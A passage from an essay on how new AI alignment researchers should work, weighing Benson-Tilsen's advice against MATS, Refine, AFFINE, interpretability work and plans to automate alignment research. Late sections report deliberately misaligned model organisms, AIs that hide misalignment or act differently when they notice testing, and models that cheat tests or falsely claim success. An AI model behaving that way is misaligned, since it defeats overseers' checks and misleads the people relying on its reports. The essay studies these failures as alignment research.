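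The choice of author is harder to reconcile with the warnings about deference. Benson-Tilsen calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI, but also holds that deferring to him was very harmful. Wei Dai, who has long written about decision theory and AI risk on LessWrong, disputed the praise. Dai said Yudkowsky had underestimated how hard even his own technical problems were, had believed a small team could win a race to AGI while also making it safe, and had encouraged deference by writing so confidently. Dai had objected at the time, and asked why people who planned to spend their careers on the subject hadn't formed their own judgement first.

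Benson-Tilsen answered that each of these questions could take a career, and that between about 2016 and 2019 he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. He felt that Dai was attacking a view he didn't hold. Some of the confusion came from Benson-Tilsen's own essay, where he had said that people could have kept deferring and still avoided the correlated failure, just by admitting that they were deferring. Dai also suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background and less good at choosing a direction. Benson-Tilsen thought that being good at the first was strong evidence of being good at the second.

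Reading a person is different from deferring to them, so the list doesn't contradict the advice. But a newcomer who has read only Yudkowsky will find it hard to tell which of his premises other informed people reject. Those premises concern the background questions on which Benson-Tilsen considers deference most dangerous. Newcomers who all follow the same list are also likely to make the same mistakes. Including one or two of Yudkowsky's serious critics would add a few days of reading and make his assumptions much easier to notice.

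### What a mentor should say

For the same reason, Benson-Tilsen asks mentors of very motivated students to give firm but abstract advice. A bouldering coach who tells a climber where to put a foot helps with only one climb. Benson-Tilsen would rather the coach tell the climber to try many more different methods, so the climber can find one the coach never thought of.

He adds that good advice should make it through the chronophone, an imaginary device from an old Yudkowsky essay. It lets a modern person talk to Archimedes, but transmits the reasoning behind a statement instead of its content. If the speaker condemns slavery only because everyone around them does, Archimedes hears a recommendation to agree with everyone around him. Similarly, a mentor who tells a student to trust a particular expert on a key question is teaching the student to trust some expert on it, which Benson-Tilsen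 thinks is probably wrong. His own reading list doesn't easily pass this test, because a student who doesn't also learn why Yudkowsky is worth reading learns only to start with whoever founded the field.

### The price of an illegible problem

Benson-Tilsen calls the most important problems illegible, meaning that it is hard to show funders, employers or colleagues why they matter or whether anyone is making progress. People who work on them can therefore expect less money, fewer positions and mentors, and less company. Some legible work on the side can partly make up for this, and he thinks the people in the area are more interesting. He also warns against needless sacrifice, because some people force themselves to give up things that they could have kept and that would have made them happier and more productive.

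He asks readers not to commit to more sacrifice than they must, and to leave themselves ways to back out. He hopes that people who know what the work would require them to give up will feel free to decline. He says it is much better to admit that one doesn't want to make those sacrifices than to take a job two steps removed from the core problems and talk oneself into believing that it addresses them. Such self-persuasion is unhealthy, and it misleads everyone else about how many people are working on the hard parts.

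An enthusiastic reader pointed out that the ability to do this work is hard to recognize, perhaps even for the person who has it. Many people believe they are good at big ideas and most of them are wrong, so funders have reason to be wary. Apparently, a gifted outsider could prove themselves only by working their way up through more conventional technical research, which would discourage experienced people from other disciplines.

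Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a big problem and said he didn't know what to do about it. He had suggested to perhaps ten people that they take some job, spend five hours a week investigating alignment entirely from scratch, write about it, and do more if they made progress. He didn't know whether this had worked for anyone, except possibly for a few people who ended up at MIRI, including him. In at least some of those cases, the job had nothing to do with AI safety. He guesses that people who take safety jobs tend to adopt their employer's opinions and lose the energy or the will to investigate on their own.

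Five hours a week is also very little. It comes to about 250 hours a year, or six weeks of full-time work. Benson-Tilsen says that he can sustain at most one serious inquiry at a time, and only if he pushes himself. The plan might show whether a person enjoys the work and has something to say, but it could hardly show whether they can solve a problem this hard. He thinks the obvious way to test that is to pay newcomers to investigate independently for one to four years, which he admits is expensive for everyone involved.

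### The dispute with MATS

He had already argued for such funding in 2024, in a long exchange under the MATS report. The report sorts researchers into three types. Connectors develop new ideas that link theory with experiment, Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing programme, and Amplifiers manage and communicate. Safety teams at the large AI companies mostly wanted Iterators. Small organizations had usually formed around one Connector's vision and seldom wanted another. Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants but preferred proposals within a few established directions to many speculative ones. One interviewee said there were already many "idea guys" without very good ideas.

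Benson-Tilsen objected that the title presented the hiring needs of existing organizations as the needs of the field. Employers' demand is a good guide to what a field needs if its members know how to turn effort into progress, as bridge engineers do. His impression was that nearly all alignment experts expected their own plans to fail, though he wasn't sure they would say so. In that case the field needs people who will try something else, and employers won't advertise for them. He also suspected that the shortage sustains itself. Because funders don't consider it important to fund unproven young people with no plan, few such people apply, and funders then see little demand. He said this was an assumption and might be false.

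Ryan Kidd replied for MATS that the report described the openings that existed, without judging which ought to exist, and that misleading newcomers about their prospects would help nobody. MATS had supported several theoretical agendas and wanted to continue. Kidd amended a footnote to say there were few opportunities for theoretical work outside the current paradigm, and MATS later changed the report's title to refer to the needs of safety teams.

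The two also disagreed about what to do. Kidd thought that three years of funding for a young person without a plan sounded much like an exploratory doctorate, and offered to consider applications for one. Benson-Tilsen answered that this would suit only students who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their supervisor. He knew of about a dozen professors on one list of academics concerned with existential risk, and guessed that one or two would welcome such a student. Kidd doubted that stipends would be enough without mentors and a way to get useful feedback, even if far more money were available.

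Kidd's description of the job market accurately reflected the interviews, but it doesn't answer Benson-Tilsen, because interviewing employers can't show whether they are right. Kidd's doubt about stipends is a stronger reply, since good mentors for this work are scarce and a person who spends three years alone on the wrong question may learn only that they made no progress.

Demand has since begun to shift toward Connectors. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations still preferred Iterators, but most technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the experimental work. Interviewees also said that three-month fellowships are often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision, which supports Benson-Tilsen's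 case for longer trials. However, the organizations did not necessarily want the people he has in mind, since an employer may want new directions for experiments on current models but have no use for someone who spends years asking what values are.

### Refine and its successors

Refine, a 2022 incubator at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried to produce the kind of researcher Benson-Tilsen wants. Conjecture reasoned that a hard problem needs many different approaches, and that most of that variety comes from conceptual researchers. The programme therefore looked for resourceful people with unusual minds who would develop their own, radically different agendas.

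None of the five participants in the first cohort did so, as the organizer, Adam Shimi, reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established ones, and a third was still developing an approach. A fourth had found an opportunity in field-building, and the fifth felt unready to work on alignment directly. Shimi still saw benefits, since the participants published about 25 posts on a specialist forum and all said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

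Shimi first blamed recruitment. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups connected with effective altruism and the rationalist community, so it attracted similar people and had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist, for example. He also thought the participants had needed explicit exercises, a quick tour of existing research and an early search for flaws in models of alignment. These needs count somewhat against keeping a mentor's advice abstract, although Benson-Tilsen recommends abstract advice only for very motivated students and would have welcomed the search for flaws.

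Five people are too few to say much about the odds. If each participant had a 10% chance of finding a radically new agenda, a cohort of five would produce none about 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Even if each had a 45% chance, about one cohort in twenty would produce none. So the result makes a very high success rate unlikely but is quite compatible with a rate that would justify the expense. When discussing Refine in 2024, Benson-Tilsen said he would ask only whether participants were well on the way to promising new directions. He and another commenter agreed that the programme had been far too short.

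Shimi ended the programme after one cohort, partly because he had come to doubt its purpose. Training people to find new directions leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment, and he preferred to work on that hard question himself.

AFFINE, a month-long seminar held at a Czech chateau in April and May 2026, is the closest recent successor. Benson-Tilsen mentored one of its organizers, Mateusz Bagiński, in 2024. Before the seminar began, the organizers said they did not expect promising research during the programme and hoped mainly to produce people who understood the problem. Mayer complained that they had no account of which skills make someone good at alignment research, or of how to teach those skills. Bagiński replied that they would put a lot of effort into teaching them, but did not expect most participants to acquire them.

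Thirty people took part. According to AFFINE's retrospective, the organizers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but participants didn't believe it and kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. The organizers had more success telling them outright that they were there for ambitious theory, not for anything they could make significant headway on in a month. Participants did much of the teaching themselves, using an app that showed who was willing to explain which topic. On average, they rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. Refine's participants were enthusiastic too, so such ratings are weak evidence of whether anyone will find a new approach, and the organizers concede that they can't measure how freely people learned to think.

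A month is still much shorter than the one to four years Benson-Tilsen has in mind. AFFINE put the cost of the seminar at about $180,000, which a private funder covered. It asked for up to $1.6 million in total, to cover the seminar and support around ten people for a further eleven months. That support works out at roughly $140,000 a person, and four years at the same rate would cost more than $600,000 each. In mid-2026 AFFINE was still hoping to start a longer fellowship. It had scheduled a second seminar for January, and its core team was asking for two months' pay at the minimum wage to prepare it.

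Other programmes offer either less time or less freedom. AIAF (2026) advertised six places on a paid eight-week fellowship for "neglected approaches", but sought people with a strong machine-learning background and expected every team to work toward a published post. The *Affiliate Program* of PrincInt (formerly PIBBSS) is closer to Benson-Tilsen's proposal. It offers researchers $6,000 to $10,000 a month for six months, which could be extended by twelve, so the full eighteen months would cost $108,000 to $180,000 in salary. According to its page, the program is not actively enrolling anyone.

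## Whether tractable research leads to the core problems

Paying people for years of open-ended inquiry makes sense only if cheaper, more measurable research won't reach the same questions. Benson-Tilsen thinks it won't because minds are so large: they have a great many parts that depend on one another, and some of their features don't fit any concept people now have. He wants researchers to talk about minds directly, at their own level, and warns that those who stick to what is neatly empirical or mathematical will stumble around "hopelessly under the streetlight". The phrase alludes to the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, and it means studying what is easy to study instead of what one needs to know. People who avoid dealing with the size of minds, he says, will do ordinary science, which he considers great but too slow to solve alignment.

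"Hopeless" and "too slow" are different complaints, because a long enough halt to AI development would give ordinary science time to succeed if it is merely slow, but more time won't help researchers who are looking in the wrong place altogether. Benson-Tilsen's best-known illustration fits the "too slow" complaint better.

### Reaching the moon from ancient Greece

A reader of the post asked what counts as alignment research if the field's leading work doesn't. The reader's examples of that work included agents that audit other models, and experiments in which a model that learned to cheat during training became more broadly misaligned unless its trainers had presented the cheating as acceptable. Benson-Tilsen replied that it "barely makes sense" to call this work alignment research, though some of it seemed good. He compared the field to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon.

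Benson-Tilsen compares most leading work to drawing nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye. He compares some interpretability to learning to grind stone, which might lead to telescopes and, much later, to camera lenses that a moon programme could use. He likens "cheese vectors", from an experiment in which researchers adjusted a maze-solving network's internal activity so that it ignored the cheese it normally sought, to mixing substances at random. That might produce something reactive, then an explosive, and eventually rocket propellant. He compares agent foundations to mathematicians amusing themselves. He thinks a community should have some of it, and it builds toward the calculus that engineers need to calculate trajectories and fuel, but that takes a very long time. Finally, he says there is a secret that neither he nor anyone he is aware of knows, which would get the Greeks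 to the moon in 100 years or solve alignment in 50.

People reached the moon through lenses, chemistry and calculus, without any such secret. In the comparison, then, tractable research does get there, and the only objection is that it takes too long. The comparison also gives no reason to think that a shortcut exists, and nobody knows of one that would have worked for the Greeks.

Benson-Tilsen remarks that current research helps make the risks visible to outsiders. If good work of that kind is worth more than alignment research at present, a newcomer who accepts his priorities might do better to run experiments at a laboratory that demonstrate those risks than to follow the guide's advice on method.

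Another commenter asked him to debate someone who thinks agent foundations is more promising than he does, and suggested Wentworth or Demski. Benson-Tilsen was willing but unsure whether he disagreed with them, since many of these researchers might say only that their work is a natural next step that could take a very long time. His strongest claim would be that some other kind of work has a better chance, and he admitted this was "basically just a guess about methodology about theory".

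Wentworth's own advice is similar but leaves more room for mathematics. He tells researchers to tackle "Hamming problems", named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. Wentworth thinks alignment researchers mostly look for clever ways to avoid the hard parts, usually by leaving them to a future AI. His examples of hard parts are understanding agency in general and understanding what happens inside neural networks, so he considers the goal of interpretability more important than Benson-Tilsen does.

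He also wants researchers to start from an intuitive story and put most of their effort into making it precise. One project began with the idea that a network built from separate modules should tolerate many changes to its parameters, because a module's internals can change without affecting its output. A reader objected that this is equally true of a network with only one module, and that two modules have to satisfy constraints in two places. The gap was easy to find because the idea had been stated so precisely. Another reader warned that people may formalize whatever is easy to formalize and gradually forget that the rest exists.

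### The dispute over interpretability

In the 2024 exchange under the MATS report, Benson-Tilsen said newcomers should be told that research on current systems is easier to fund and check but is inevitably streetlighting. He calls it streetlighting because he does not regard language models as minds, and because he thinks interpretability researchers look inside them for things people already understand, when they should be working out what one would need to recognize in a mind to know its effects.

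Researchers can sometimes make a core problem tractable. One critic thought interpretability could move closer to the hard part by studying how an AI's concepts correspond to human ones, which is the difficulty in the diamond vault example. When Benson-Tilsen answered that empirical work of this kind finds only recognizable concepts, another critic said that hardly anyone had tried the harder version. This second critic estimated that only 100 to 1,000 people did interpretability for a living, so a question could stay untouched simply because none of them had picked it.

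The same critic argued that tools accumulate. Dictionary learning, a technique for splitting a network's activity into recognizable features, began as a way of describing networks. Anthropic later used it to make "Golden Gate Claude", a model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The critic also expected the most useful research to come from people who try something simple, get a surprising result and follow it up. On this view, researchers can't pick the best projects in advance by asking which parts look hardest, just as a climber can't identify the hardest part of a mountain before reaching base camp.

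Benson-Tilsen replied that one can rule out a whole region of research by showing that any solution must have some property which everything in that region lacks. He added that researchers are not guaranteed a pleasant, measurable path. But he did describe an experiment that would be closer to what he wants. In it, a mind gambles and predicts simple physical systems without any explicit idea of probability. An observer who sees only part of the mind's internals has to notice that probabilistic reasoning is spreading through it before the mind puts the idea into words. Even this is the easy version, because the observer already knows what probability is.

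The example counts against "inevitably", since he had just described an empirical study that goes beyond the streetlight. He still preferred theory. When asked how a theorist would get feedback from reality, he recommended looking at human minds, mainly by thinking carefully about one's own thinking. The critic replied that their own brain misled them at every opportunity.

A third commenter thought interpretability was already heading toward these questions, for example through research on how networks change during training. Benson-Tilsen replied that this sounded like a promise to consider them later, which is what streetlighting looks like. The field's later direction partly supports him. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls for more researchers to use empirical feedback from proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the problems they ultimately care about. It argues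 that more capable models let researchers study new questions empirically. This approach may well produce useful tools, but it ties the choice of question more closely to what researchers can measure now.

### Reading an alien computer

Benson-Tilsen set out his deeper objection in April 2024, in a dialogue called *Koan: divining alien datastructures from RAM activations*. An explorer finds a working alien computer and can watch its memory switching on and off. The computer is running a program that uses a hash table, but the explorer has never come across hash tables or anything like them. A hash table puts each item in a slot calculated from the item itself, so that the program can find it again without searching. A very simple one might store numbers by the rule

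slot = (*a* × number) mod 11,

where "mod 11" means the remainder after dividing by 11. If *a* is 3, the numbers 5 and 9 go into slots 4 and 5. If *a* is 7, they go into slots 2 and 8. Some real programs change such a constant every time they start, so the same data leave a different pattern in memory. An expert might work out the rule. Someone without the concept wouldn't know what to look for.

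The dialogue advises programming a computer to do something substantial, such as running a large business. Anyone who does this will probably need fast lookup eventually and learn what a hash table is by inventing one. Similarly, to understand minds, a person should try to think well, observe and alter how they do it, and derive principles from the results. Benson-Tilsen grants that studying a computer's memory would work in the very long run, but he denies that predicting the memory's next state counts as understanding. A person who understood hash tables could build one from scratch, adapt the idea to another purpose or explain it in a few paragraphs.

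The analogy works because the alien programmer and the explorer face the same problem and arrive at the same solution. It applies to minds only if AGI shares important structure with human thought, which nobody has established. The explorer also finds out quickly whether a program works, because a bad hash table is slow or loses data, whereas a bad theory of one's own values might seem satisfactory for years.

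Dmitry Vaintrob answered the dialogue in *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*. He compared the alien computer to physics, which he said people decoded mostly by ordinary science. Between 1900 and 1925, physicists patched together rules about which orbits electrons could occupy. Everyone admitted that the rules made no sense, but they roughly matched the measurements. Heisenberg then found a better theory by treating a table of numbers from this patchwork as a matrix. Vaintrob concluded that sloppy, temporary ideas can lead to the right theory by many routes. A reader objected that physicists have almost unlimited data and can check their theories easily. Vaintrob thought research on neural networks had even more of both advantages, though its goals are messier.

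He is right about the data, but his point about checking is harder to accept. An experimenter can test whether a feature predicts what a model does today, but not whether an account of the model's values will still hold after the model has changed itself.

### Misaligned models made on purpose

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also believes that the hard parts lie ahead, but he expects experiments to reach them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published the same month as Benson-Tilsen's guide, he writes that most current models are pretty well aligned and that developers have so far met only easy versions of the problem, in which people can still review what models do and recognize when they misbehave. The problem becomes hard when the work is too complex to review, or when models hide their misalignment well. He worries most about training AIs on long tasks in the real world,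 such as running a company, because such tasks reward gathering resources and power. Early in 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic.

Hubinger puts much of his hope in model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned. Because the researchers know what is wrong, they can tell whether a method detects or repairs it. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on invented documents about AIs that tailor their answers to the reward model, the system that scores those answers. The documents claimed that reward models give higher scores for oddities such as chocolate in recipes. The researchers then rewarded the model for only some of these oddities, and it picked up the others as well.

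A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post reasonably cited this experiment as a clue to what values are. The model was rewarded for a few acts and developed broader dispositions through an idea of what sort of agent it is. But the researchers had supplied that idea. Benson-Tilsen is concerned with minds that develop concepts nobody gave them, and researchers can only build kinds of misalignment they have already thought of. Hubinger plans to learn from cases that people can check and generalize to cases they can't, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that this generalization will work. Both think these experiments provide evidence that the hard problems are real, which the rest of the world needs to see before it will invest in solving them.

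### How much time there is

In a 2025 debate with Demski, Benson-Tilsen argued against confidence that AGI will come soon. Demski, who had mentioned figures between 30% and 60%, said Benson-Tilsen's probability for AGI by 2030 was 0.5% to 1%. Benson-Tilsen thought even 10% would probably lead people to make bad strategic decisions. In his view, current systems lack the ability, which nearly every child has, to build a world of concepts from scratch.

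These forecasts matter for a method that might take fifty years. Suppose the chance of AGI is the same in every five-year period. At 1% per period, the research has about a 90% chance of finishing before AGI arrives (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but at 30% it has less than a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). The advice therefore suits people who share his forecast, or a world that has agreed to stop developing AGI. Others have been moving away from his forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that its author's probability of AI fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028 rose from 15% to just under 30%. The author expected the strongest short-term gains on software tasks that are easy to check and need little new thinking.

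In early 2026, someone asked Benson-Tilsen whether AI solutions to some of Paul Erdős's open problems had changed his mind. He answered "very little" and added that he hadn't evaluated the results. He distinguished proving something new from inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting. He said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts from the models' reasoning and building theories on them.

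AI systems have solved more open problems since then. *hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that within a couple of months AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Several AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year earlier, models reached the gold-medal standard, but all of them failed the sixth problem, typically the hardest.

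In the 2025 discussion, Benson-Tilsen attributed earlier AI discoveries to "chewing through" algebra, and the same may be true of some newer ones. The proofs should still make anyone less confident that AI is decades away from original thought. They don't settle whether AI meets his own test, which depends on whether mathematicians find concepts in the proofs that they want to use elsewhere.

### Handing the work to AI

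AI systems that can prove such theorems might also do alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses how they could do this in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He sorts research by how people can check it. Some research can be checked by whether it improves a number. Ordinary empirical science usually has no single number to improve, but experiments still settle many disputes. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can only think and argue, and he thinks they have a weak record of judging the results.

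Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, because people can check it fairly well. The automated researchers would then run huge numbers of experiments on ways of checking conceptual work. They could test methods for using AIs to help people judge arguments, and study whether an AI that is reliable on tasks people can check is also reliable on tasks they can't. Carlsmith assumes that a safe superintelligence will require conceptual advances, but he is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

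One commenter suspected an unintentional shell game, because it was unclear which alignment work had to be done before this AI existed and which the AI would do afterwards. Carlsmith replied that his analysis wouldn't change much if readers assumed a more capable AI that was ready to take over the research entirely.

Another objection is that nobody can confirm an AI's claim that a theory is missing nothing, though a person can often check a missing idea that the AI supplies. Carlsmith expected the same problem in other sciences, where companies will have strong incentives to overcome it. But the objection is especially serious if Benson-Tilsen is right that alignment research lacks whole concepts, since the most important errors would then be omissions.

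Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried than Carlsmith about checking automated research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that such research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous AI one time in five. If their errors are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 times, since 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. But if all five rely on the AI not realizing that it is being tested, they can all fail when it does realize. Bowkis and colleagues note that physics corrected its errors through repeated trials, whereas an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned AI before anyone found the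 mistake. They also cite failures in current models. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

Hubinger supports automation but wants people to keep working on the hard parts themselves. Otherwise, he argues, they won't know what they are building the automated researcher to do, and can't judge how well it is doing.

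The first stage of Carlsmith's plan has begun. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that reduce failures such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The paper focuses on these failures partly because public benchmarks can measure them, and contrasts them with harder tasks such as finding out what a model knows. Christiano and colleagues illustrated that problem with the vault.

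This work tests fixes with evaluations chosen in advance, so deciding whether a fix has succeeded doesn't require open-ended human judgement. Someone trying to work out what values are has no such evaluation to give the agents, though the agents could still help by running experiments or looking for flaws in proposals.

Success on measurable failures may not carry over to such questions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models also produce convincing but false proofs and oversell unfinished work, and that this appears to get worse on harder tasks. These weaknesses are a particular handicap in a field where nobody can yet say what a right answer would look like. But if Redwood Research's forecast is even roughly right, a newcomer starting a four-year inquiry today can't count on them lasting until it ends.
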